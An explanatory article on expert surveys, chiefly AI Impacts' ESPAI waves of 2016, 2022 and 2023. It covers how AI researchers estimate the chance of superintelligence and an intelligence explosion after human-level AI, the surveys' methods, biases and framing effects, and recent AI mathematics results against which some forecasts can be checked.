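# Expert Survey Forecasts of Superintelligence Soon After Human-Level AI

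## What did the surveys ask, and of whom?

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has asked published AI researchers what would happen once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gives about a 10% chance that AI becomes vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of that point. The median chance of this happening within thirty years was 50% in the 2016 survey and 60% in the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

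The figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran with academic collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Much of the questionnaire is about when AI will be able to fold laundry, write a best-selling novel or replace a surgeon. A short block of questions near the start is about what happens after AI surpasses human workers at everything, and the idea behind these questions is decades older than the survey.

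### Background

In a 1965 essay, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can, and its successors would do better still. The phrase now means a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, the research yields better AI, and progress accelerates sharply. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018), the paper on the first wave of the survey, traces the idea to Good and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014.

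Definitions of superintelligence vary, but in the ESPAI survey question it means AI that is vastly better than humans at all professions. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. It matters for planning because a society with thirty years to adjust has time to try a policy, see it fail and try another, which is mostly impossible in two years.

People who agree that machines will reach human level still disagree about how fast they will progress. The Slate Star Codex blog post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) discusses one such dispute. Human brains are much more like each other than like the brains of other animals, which suggests that little engineering separates an ordinary mind from a brilliant one and that AI might cross the human range quickly. But data from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who also leads the ESPAI, showed that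 computers took decades to go from mediocre human performance to genius level in one field after another. Neither argument quite applies to Good's case, in which machines rather than people do the research.

Because no takeoff has happened yet, forecasters rely on indirect evidence such as hardware trends, economic models and expert judgment. In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues justify polling AI researchers by their familiarity with the technology and its past progress, but concede that they are not experts in forecasting. The 2018 paper acknowledged that political experts have predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation, but argued that long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been impressively regular, and that AI experts could use such regularity in their forecasts. It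 added that pooling many predictions can greatly improve on one picked at random. The argument from regular progress supports predictions of when milestones will be reached better than it supports predictions of an intelligence explosion, which would break the trend.

### High-level machine intelligence

The questions about what comes afterwards start from what AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). By the survey's definition, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts asked respondents to leave out any aspect of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

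"Every task" means that HLMI has not arrived if people still do even one task better. AI that outdid people at all office work but could not wire a house as well as an electrician would not qualify. "More cheaply" rules out a machine that performs surgery better than any surgeon but costs more to run than a surgeon does to employ. "Feasibility, not adoption" instead makes the date earlier, because HLMI arrives when machines could do all the work, even if law, habit or slow investment keeps people in their jobs for years. Any period that respondents count from HLMI therefore starts when this becomes technically possible, perhaps long before most employers have replaced anyone.

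The designers deliberately made the definition stricter than the one they started from, which came from Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. That earlier expert poll, which also asked about the first two and the first thirty years after human-level AI, required only that a machine carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. Grace and colleagues note that a less demanding definition should, all else equal, produce earlier predicted dates. It should also leave a larger gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, because an AI that has only just matched the typical worker in most professions is further from being vastly better at all of them than an AI that already beats human workers at every task.

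Some ESPAI respondents answered a question about full automation of labor (FAOL), a related milestone that covers occupations instead of tasks, but the questions about later developments are about what happens after HLMI.

### The three questions

The headline figures come from the first question, which begins "Assume that HLMI will exist at some point". Respondents then give the percentage chance that there will be machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions", both "within two years of that point" and "within thirty years". The thirty-year period includes the first two years, so the second percentage should be at least as large as the first. A note in brackets explains "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a machine workforce only somewhat more skilled than people but costing a thousandth as much would satisfy the wording. The 2018 paper paraphrases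 the question as being about "all tasks", but the questionnaire's wording is "all professions".

A second question makes the same assumption and uses the same two periods, but is about the world's technology rather than AI's abilities. It asks for the chance that the "rate of global technological improvement will dramatically increase" as a result of machine intelligence, and gives a factor of ten as an example. Either event could happen without the other. Even with vastly superior AI, clinical trials, building permits and the construction of new factories might delay a tenfold speedup in technology as a whole. A very large number of AI researchers only slightly better than human ones might speed up technology without being vastly better at anything, though if they were cheap enough, they would also count as superintelligence under the gloss about cost.

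The third question presents a modern version of Good's argument: if AI systems do "nearly all research and development", improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and in less than five years this loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" (more than ten times as fast). Respondents rate how likely the argument is to be "broadly correct" by choosing one of five bands, from "quite unlikely (0-20%)" to "quite likely (81-100%)". Because the argument concludes only that the loop "could" have this effect, a respondent can rate it as probably correct and still doubt that the speedup will happen.

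All three questions are conditional, and none is about when HLMI will arrive. Someone who expects HLMI in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2150 can both answer 10% for the two years after it arrives. The first two questions are explicitly conditional on HLMI. The third is conditional on AI doing nearly all research and development, but it appears under the same HLMI definition in the questionnaire, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint on the 2023 wave, treats it as a question about the time after HLMI.

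The wording has stayed the same across the waves. The same three questions appear in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the questionnaire for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and the page on the third wave, its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). One sentence of the 2024 preprint gives the longer period as 20 years, but the preprint's table of results and the questionnaires all give 30. A change in the answers between waves therefore cannot be due to the wording of these questions, but it could be due to a change in who answered.

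### Who answered

For the first wave, the team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published papers in 2015 at either of two major machine learning conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Of these, 352 (21%) responded between May 3 and June 28, 2016. The team paid respondents to take the survey, which lasted about 12 minutes, and did not mention its content in the invitation.

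The 2022 wave drew on the same two conferences. AI Impacts divided the 2021 authors at random between its own survey and another team's, and wrote to about 4,271 people. It received 738 responses, some partial, between June 12 and August 3, a response rate of 17%. People who had taken part in 2016, or in a related 2019 survey, received the questions they had answered before instead of a new random selection, so that the researchers could compare the same people's answers over time.

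In 2023 AI Impacts expanded its survey to six venues by adding three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It invited every author it could reach instead of a random half. The team collected about 21,800 names from 2022 publications and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. Of the people reached, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

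In a small experiment, the team offered $50 to about 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, and the team then offered everyone $50 or an equivalent charitable donation. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to make it harder for people to opt in or out based on their opinions. The emails weakened this precaution by linking to earlier ESPAI surveys and naming some of the researchers and their institutions.

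The 2023 survey recruited beyond NeurIPS and ICML, which makes its results harder to compare with earlier ones. Grace and colleagues checked the effect of this by comparing 2023 participants who had published at either conference with those who had not. The two groups' forecast dates for HLMI differed by about three months. The table reporting this comparison covers only arrival dates, so it is indirect evidence about the answers on superintelligence.

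The number of people behind any one figure can be much smaller than the total of 2,778 respondents, because the software assigned each person a random subset of the questions to keep the questionnaire short. The team assigned more people to the questions it considered more important. In 2023, a question on whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity received 2,704 answers, and 1,714 people gave usable dates for HLMI. The three questions about an intelligence explosion went to much smaller groups, and each participant in that block received only one of them. The table shows the number of answers alongside the size of each wave.

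| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| People contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Responses | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Answers: AI vastly better than humans, within 2 years | 213 | 371 | 281 |
| Answers: AI vastly better than humans, within 30 years | 214 | 371 | 282 |
| Answers: dramatic technological speed-up, within 2 years | 225 | 339 | 298 |
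| Answers: dramatic technological speed-up, within 30 years | 225 | 339 | 297 |
| Answers: explosion argument broadly correct | 232 | 386 | 299 |

The 2023 survey was the largest, but it produced fewer answers about superintelligence than the 2022 survey. Its medians come from about 280 people, roughly one in ten respondents, while the 2022 medians come from half of all respondents. Because the assignment was random, those 280 should resemble the other respondents apart from chance variation. In the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the three questions received more answers in total than there were respondents, so some people must have answered more than one. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) confirms this for 2016, since it includes correlations between the answers of people who received two of the questions.

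### From answers to a single figure

For the two questions that ask for percentages, AI Impacts reports the plain median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The median doesn't depend on how far the other answers lie from it. If five people answered 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 80%, the median would be 10% and the mean about 25%, and raising the last answer to 100% wouldn't change the median. AI Impacts takes the medians for two years and for thirty years separately, so the two figures may have come from different people. For the question about the argument, the median is one of the five bands.

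The better-known ESPAI dates, such as an even chance of HLMI by 2047 in the 2023 wave, come from a different procedure. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them name the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and the other half give the probability that it exists in 10, 20 and 40 years. The researchers fit a smooth curve, the cumulative form of the gamma distribution, to each person's three points. The result is a function Fᵢ(t), the probability that respondent i gives to HLMI existing within t years. They then average the curves of all n respondents:

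F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The published date is the year in which the averaged curve, F(t), reaches 50%. Because the average includes every respondent's full curve, even those of people who expect HLMI very soon or almost never, this date can differ from the median of the raw answers. In 2016, the median answer to the version with fixed probabilities was a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years. The averaged curve, which also included the respondents who were given fixed years, reached 50% at 45 years.

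The two kinds of figure do not combine into a forecast for superintelligence. Multiplying the 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and the 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI would mix an average of curves with a median of single answers, mostly from different people. It would also assume that the speed of takeoff does not depend on when HLMI arrives, and the ESPAI did not ask whether it does.

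## What did AI researchers answer, and do other surveys agree?

AI researchers gave almost the same median answers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Only one of the five figures changed, by ten percentage points.

| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions, within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions, within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |
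| Dramatic technological speedup (e.g. tenfold), within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatic technological speedup (e.g. tenfold), within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Intelligence explosion argument broadly correct | about even chance (41–60%) | about even chance (41–60%) | about even chance (41–60%) |

The survey's 50% figure for superintelligence within thirty years is the 2016 result, which AI Impacts published on its page about the first wave. People often quote it as current, and its age is easy to miss because the first wave was so widely read. The resulting paper was the 16th "most discussed" in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology (2025).

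The rise in the median from 50% to 60% means that the typical answer went from undecided about whether superintelligence would follow within thirty years to thinking it somewhat more likely than not. This is only weak evidence that opinion shifted, because the two medians come from a few hundred people each, most of them different people. Respondents also tend to give probabilities in round numbers, so a small change in the mix of answers can move the median by ten points.

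Researchers changed their forecasts of when HLMI would arrive much more than their forecasts of what would follow it. Grace and colleagues put the year with an even chance of HLMI at 2061 in the 2016 wave, 2060 in the 2022 wave and 2047 in the 2023 wave. Between the last two waves, when ChatGPT came out, the even-odds year for full automation of labor also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116, but the medians for what happens after HLMI did not change. Researchers apparently took the progress of that period as a sign that HLMI was closer, but not that AI would advance faster after HLMI arrived.

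AI Impacts ran a fourth wave in 2024. Katja Grace described its results as "coming soon" in the *FAQ*, dated October 31, 2025. The AI Impacts blog still had no post about them in January 2026, which left 2023 as the latest wave with public results.

### Disagreement among respondents

The median was 10%, but respondents were divided. In the 2017 preprint on the first wave, Grace and colleagues gave the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers, for both two-year questions. For superintelligence, it ran from 1% to 25%, so about a quarter of respondents gave superintelligence within two years of HLMI a chance of 1% or less, and another quarter gave it at least 25%. For a dramatic technological speedup within two years, the range was 5% to 50%, so about a quarter thought this at least as likely as not.

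The quartiles also imply that the mean chance of superintelligence within two years was between 9% and 34%. It would be 9% if each quarter of respondents had given the lowest answers the quartiles allow (0%, 1%, 10% and 25%), and 34% if they had given the highest (1%, 10%, 25% and 100%). The mean is probably above the median of 10%, because an answer can be at most 10 points below the median but up to 90 points above it. In 2023, the mean was also above the median for another unlikely outcome, that HLMI would be extremely bad for humanity in the long run. AI Impacts reports a mean chance of 9% and a median of 5%.

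For the question about the intelligence explosion argument, AI Impacts published the share of respondents who chose each band:

| How likely is the argument to be broadly correct? | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |

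"About even chance" is the median answer, but fewer than a quarter of respondents chose it in any wave. The other answers were spread over the whole scale, with more below the middle band than above it (47% against 29% in 2023). If about ten of the 299 people who answered in 2023 had chosen "unlikely" instead of "about even chance", the median would have been "unlikely". The margin in 2016 was even smaller. The 2017 preprint gives slightly different percentages for 2016, with the two lowest bands adding up to exactly 50%.

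Because so many respondents chose the middle answer, the same results can support opposite summaries. AI Impacts points out that 54% of respondents in 2022 gave the argument at least about an even chance, compared with 51% in 2016. But 67% of the 2022 respondents gave it at most about an even chance. One chart in the 2025 journal article prints the percentage bands in reverse order, so "quite likely" appears next to 0–20%. The table above follows the questionnaire.

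The 2016 survey included a question about whether people's concerns over future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 74 respondents described the misunderstandings they considered most important. Five said people wrongly expect sudden or surprising events, and thirteen said people underestimate how far away human-level AI is at the current rate of progress.

In their 2017 preprint, Grace and her coauthors called explosive progress after HLMI "possible but improbable", citing the two-year medians of 10% and 20%. In the 2025 article, which covers all three questions, Grace and colleagues wrote that the median participant did not overall expect an intelligence explosion but gave "substantial credence" to the possibility. The second description sounds more open to the idea, but the two-year medians behind it are the same as in 2016. Both descriptions fit the two-year answers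 better than the thirty-year ones. A thirty-year median of 60% means that at least half of the respondents considered superintelligence more likely than not within that time, though not necessarily at a speed that deserves to be called an explosion.

### Other groups of experts

The earlier poll by Müller and Bostrom shows how much the answer can depend on whom one asks. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, they polled four groups in 2012 and 2013:

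- participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI
- participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence
- the 100 most cited authors in AI

Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied. The AGI conferences supplied 72 of the replies, and the most cited authors supplied 29.

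Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reports that, across all four groups, the median estimate of the chance of superintelligence was 10% within two years of human-level AI and 75% within thirty years. For the most cited authors alone, the medians were 5% and 50%. The 25-point gap in the thirty-year estimates comes entirely from the choice of group, and it is larger than any change the ESPAI recorded in seven years.

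The AGI participants probably account for much of this difference, since they made up over 40% of the sample. Most people who attend conferences on building human-level AI already think the goal is realistic, and many of these participants were familiar with Good's argument. The most cited authors did not select themselves in this way. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly known as Open Philanthropy, compared several early AI timeline surveys and found that only the poll of this group avoided three common problems, one of which was choosing participants without an objective criterion.

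Only 29 of the 100 most cited researchers replied, so a handful of people could have shifted the group's medians. Those who replied also disagreed widely about when human-level AI would arrive. Their median year for an even chance of it was 2050, but the mean was 2072, with a standard deviation of 110 years.

The ESPAI's thirty-year medians of 50% and 60% are much closer to the answer of the most cited authors than to the figure for all four groups. This makes sense, because the ESPAI also chose people by their publications. The comparison is only rough, since the two polls defined both human-level AI and superintelligence differently. The ESPAI's stricter definition of human-level AI should raise its figures. Its definition of superintelligence should lower them, because it covers all professions, while Müller and Bostrom asked about AI that greatly surpasses every human in most professions.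 Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

More recent interviews also found a division between groups, with academics more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier AI companies. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from both groups in August and September 2025. The interviewers worked from a common set of topics but could follow up on what each person said. The interviews covered how AI might take over AI research, the milestones along the way, and where researchers disagree about an intelligence explosion.

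Such a divide has at least two plausible explanations. Company researchers see unreleased systems and use them in their own work, so they may know more about how far automation has gone. They may also have joined companies that are trying to build very advanced AI because they already expected rapid progress. Interviews with 25 people cannot separate these explanations or show how common each view is across the field.

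The divide matters for the ESPAI because most of its respondents come from universities, including 82% in the 2016 wave. If company researchers in general are more likely to expect an explosion, a survey with more of them would probably have produced higher medians.

The interviews and the ESPAI also used different starting points. Field, Douglas and Krueger's definition of an intelligence explosion requires only AI that can develop better AI, which may exist well before HLMI. A researcher who expects the explosion to begin before HLMI might think that AI would already far surpass people in most fields by the time it could do every task. On the ESPAI's two-year question, this researcher would give a high probability of superintelligence soon after HLMI, but the answer would not show that they expected most of the acceleration to come earlier.

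### Polls about arrival dates

Some polls ask when superintelligence will arrive rather than how soon it would follow human-level AI. The best known is a one-question survey by Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI. In March 2016, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent it on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, who are recognized for significant contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it.

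Of the 193 people contacted for Etzioni's 2016 survey, 80 replied. Many summaries mistakenly give 193 as the number of respondents. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 67% expected superintelligence in more than 25 years, 25% answered "never", 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, and nobody expected it within ten years. Etzioni presented the results in an *MIT Technology Review* article as evidence that experts do not see superintelligent AI as a threat.

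The Fellows' answers are compatible with those of the ESPAI respondents of the same year, though they sound more skeptical. A Fellow who expected human-level AI in 2060 and superintelligence a month later believed in an extremely fast takeoff, yet would have chosen "more than 25 years", as would colleagues who thought the step from one to the other would take a century. The 2016 ESPAI forecast put an even chance of HLMI 45 years away, so many of its respondents would probably have chosen the same answer in Etzioni's poll.

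The "never" answers, which made up 25% of responses, are also hard to compare, because some respondents may have thought that machines would never reach human level, and others that machines would reach it but not go far beyond it. Only the second view is about what happens after HLMI. The ESPAI avoids this ambiguity by asking respondents to assume that HLMI will exist.

Newer forecasting projects also tend to focus on dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents the eighth wave of a panel that includes AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and members of the public. Panelists forecast when AGI would arrive, how AI would affect society by 2040, and how quickly AI systems would become able to complete longer tasks.

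A forecast date for AGI doesn't show how long the forecaster expects the step from there to superintelligence to take. Subtracting the median year for AGI from the median year for superintelligence can also give a badly wrong answer. Suppose three forecasters expect AGI in 2030, 2040 and 2060, and superintelligence in 2062, 2041 and 2061 respectively. The median years, 2040 and 2061, are 21 years apart, but two of the three forecasters expect a gap of only one year, so the median gap is one year. To learn how long people think the step would take, a survey has to ask each of them about it directly, as the ESPAI and Müller and Bostrom did.

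## What do the numbers mean, and how reliable are they?

The 2023 medians were a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI and a 60% chance within thirty years. A respondent who held both views would see a 50% chance of superintelligence arriving between two and thirty years after HLMI. This is a simplification, because the two medians may come from different people.

### A worked example

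Suppose the chance of superintelligence arriving is the same every year until it arrives. If that chance is 10% over two years, or about 5.1% a year, then the chance of going thirty years without superintelligence is 0.90¹⁵, or about 21%, because thirty years contain fifteen two-year periods. The chance of it arriving within thirty years is therefore about 79%, higher than the 60% the imaginary respondent gives.

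The yearly chance must therefore fall after the first two years. If superintelligence has not come by then, the chance that it comes in the next 28 years is

(0.60 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.56

Spread evenly, this is about 2.9% a year, just over half the earlier rate. If the yearly chance were constant, a 60% chance within thirty years would imply only about 6% within the first two, so the respondent gives extra weight to an early jump. They also give a 40% chance that superintelligence will take more than thirty years or never arrive.

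Someone can hold these beliefs without expecting anything special to happen in the first two years. Suppose they give a 20% chance to a "fast" world, where superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within two years and is certain to arrive within thirty. They give the other 80% to a "slow" world, where it cannot arrive within two years and has a 50% chance of arriving within thirty. Their overall probability of superintelligence is then 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. If two years pass without it, their probability of being in the fast world drops from 20% to 11%, so their yearly estimate falls.

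The 56% is calculated for the imaginary respondent, and the median among the survey's participants could differ. If one person answered 1% and 30%, a second 10% and 95%, and a third 30% and 60%, the medians would again be 10% and 60%. But their chances for the later 28 years would be 29%, 94% and 43%, with a median of 43%.

### Do the answers fit together?

The median respondent gave a tenfold technological speedup a 20% chance of happening within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within thirty years. The median respondent also gave the argument for such a speedup in less than five years about an even chance of being correct. These answers can both be right, because the chance of a speedup within five years must lie between 20% and 80%. If the yearly chance stays constant after the second year, the five-year chance is about 31%.

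That is still below 41%, the bottom of the "about even chance" band, but the wording can explain the difference, because the argument is only that such a speedup "could" happen, and its feedback loop may start before HLMI.

The thirty-year answers are harder to reconcile. Anyone who gave 80% to a tenfold speedup and 60% to superintelligence would have to give at least 20% to a speedup without superintelligence. If the speedup began early, that would mean more than a century's worth of progress at the old pace, and still no AI vastly better or cheaper than human workers. This is possible, especially if the speedup came late, but few people would give it a one-in-five chance unprompted. Probably nobody had to consider this combination, because no 2023 participant received both questions.

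### Two dates for nearly the same event

Forecasts of human-level AI itself conflict much more. Participants who forecast when machines could do every task gave far earlier dates than those who forecast when machines could do every job. The table shows the years in which Grace and colleagues' combined forecasts reach a 10% and a 50% chance.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI (all tasks) | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
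| 10% chance of FAOL (all occupations) | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of HLMI (all tasks) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of FAOL (all occupations) | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Given the definitions, the gap should be much smaller than 69 years. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation.

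The gap also conflicts with the answers about superintelligence. AI that is vastly better than humans at all professions would also meet the definition of FAOL, which requires much less. If HLMI arrived in 2047, the median respondent would consider superintelligence more likely than not by 2077. Yet the combined forecast for FAOL does not reach even odds until 2116, 39 years later.

Differences between the people who answered each question are unlikely to explain the gap. The software chose the HLMI and FAOL groups at random, so their opinions should differ only by chance, and chance would hardly produce a gap of more than sixty years in all three waves. No individual gave contradictory answers, because each person answered only one of the two questions. Still, if people would have given consistent answers to both, the two groups' forecasts would have matched.

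The method of averaging explains more of the gap, but not all of it. Both dates come from averaged curves, so averaging alone can't explain why they differ, but it can magnify a difference. The team entered answers such as "never" as 100 million years. If 40% of a group thinks some jobs will never be automatable, the group's average reaches 50% only once the other 60% are, on average, 83% sure that all jobs are automatable. A moderate number of such answers can delay the date by decades. The superintelligence figures are medians, which extreme answers barely affect, so some of the conflict between 60% and 2116 may come from comparing a median with a date from an averaged curve.

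The forecasts for FAOL were probably later than those for HLMI because of the question's wording and the questions that came before it. Before forecasting FAOL, participants estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, usually in computing and mathematics or in the sciences. Thinking about hard cases probably made full automation seem further away. In 2023 the forecasts for surgeons and AI researchers were also later than the one for HLMI, although HLMI includes everything a surgeon does, which suggests that thinking about even a single job made people more cautious than thinking about "every task".

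Unlike the FAOL question, the HLMI question also included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption". This could explain part of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if participants considered a lasting disruption very likely. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know the cause.

The superintelligence question mentions professions, but participants had just read the definition of HLMI, which is about tasks. If they had been as cautious about professions as the FAOL group was about occupations, few would have given a 60% chance within thirty years. AI Impacts used only one version of the question, so nobody knows how much lower the answers would have been if participants had first read a list of occupations such as surgeon and salesperson.

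### Other effects of wording

The surveys ask for date forecasts in two formats, which produce a well-measured framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its substance. In 2023, people asked for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while people asked for the probability of HLMI by a given year put it 34 years away. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found the same pattern in a separate 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, where asking for years made the forecasts 57% shorter.

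The superintelligence question uses fixed periods, the format that produces slower forecasts. If the effect carries over, the same people would have described a faster takeoff if they had given the number of years after HLMI at which superintelligence would have a 50% chance. The 10% and 60% may therefore be lower than another format would produce. However, the conflict with FAOL suggests that different wording could have produced lower numbers.

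A 2023 study of existential risk by Karger and colleagues found a more extreme effect. College graduates gave probabilities of a catastrophe from AI that were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the survey showed them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Critics conclude that people who write 5% in a survey may mean a far smaller probability.

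Katja Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that participants who had thought more about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher risks. Her first argument is even stronger for the 10% median for superintelligence within two years. Many participants who answered 1% may have meant much less, but lowering their answers would not change the median, because those answers are already below it.

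### Who took part, and who paid

Most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not respond, and those who did might hold unusual views. The 2023 response rate of 15% is not low for a survey of this kind. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. A sample can still be biased when the response rate is normal, so the team also looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who did not.

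Respondents and non-respondents differed most in where they worked. Researchers in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Zhang and colleagues had also found academics and less-cited researchers overrepresented in 2019.

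The shortage of industry researchers may have lowered the superintelligence medians, given the divide the recent interviews found. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so having too few of them probably makes the HLMI dates slightly too late. The team did not check whether any of these groups differed on superintelligence.

Critics worry more about the opposite bias, that people already concerned about advanced AI are more likely to take part. Grace thinks this probably happens, but that there are too few such people to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Few people quit after seeing the questions. About 15% of those who opened the survey answered nothing, but 95% of those who answered at least one question finished.

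Her best evidence is about extinction risk. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same median, 5%, as the whole group. No such comparison exists for superintelligence, but we can work out a bad case. Suppose that the most interested 10% of respondents all gave answers above the median and should not be in the sample. Without them, the new median would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is probably still 10% or a little less for the two-year question. Removing them would have a larger effect on the rating of the intelligence explosion argument. In 2023, 47% of respondents chose one of the two lowest bands. They would make up 52% of the smaller group, so the median would fall from "about even chance" to "unlikely".

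Another objection is that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which paid for the 2023 survey, also support work on reducing risks from advanced AI. Grace replies that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders. She adds that much of the money went to the respondents, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias only to reintroduce it for the funders' sake.

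This is a better answer to the charge of deliberate distortion than to the subtler charge that people who share their funders' outlook may choose questions that reflect it. The post-HLMI questions have at least kept the same wording since 2016. The team also registered its 2023 analysis in advance and published the anonymized answers, which others can check. AI Impacts has since published an outside reanalysis by Tom Adamczewski, with open code, announced in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

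The organizers' affiliations might also have attracted certain people. In 2022, Grace sent invitations under different combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. The logo combinations all drew response rates of 8–9% before reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment, since she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

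### How much had respondents thought about it?

The evidence that most respondents are not activists also shows that many had thought little about the subject. Only 7.6% had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI or something similar would arrive. Many of the others presumably formed their views on superintelligence during the survey, which took around 16 minutes. Their expertise is in building AI systems, but estimating how quickly machines would improve after surpassing people at everything also requires judgments about economics, hardware and the organization of research.

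Opinions formed this way may not be stable. Zhang and colleagues found 49 people who had answered the same HLMI question in both 2016 and 2019. The group's even-odds date moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076, though only three years had passed. The change was not statistically significant in a group this small.

Grace considers the forecasts rough estimates, not reliable predictions. She thinks they should lead to more careful analysis rather than to decisions based on the exact numbers. She defends collecting them because every AI policy already depends on someone's guess about the future, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of a few officials.

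### The forecasting record

Some of the 2023 forecasts can already be compared with events, and the largest known error is in mathematics. One milestone required AI to take a list of famous open problems and "solve one without more input from humans". The list could include the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Respondents expected AI to reach this milestone about twenty years after writing a bestselling novel, which AI Impacts put at around 2030. That puts the mathematics milestone at about 2050, slightly later than the forecast for HLMI.

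On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

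The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize Problem, does not quite meet the milestone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. An expert who steers the work for months gives more input than the milestone allows.

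A result from September 2026 fits the wording much better. OpenAI gave an unreleased model the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, and after about 88 hours its agents had solved the one that asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

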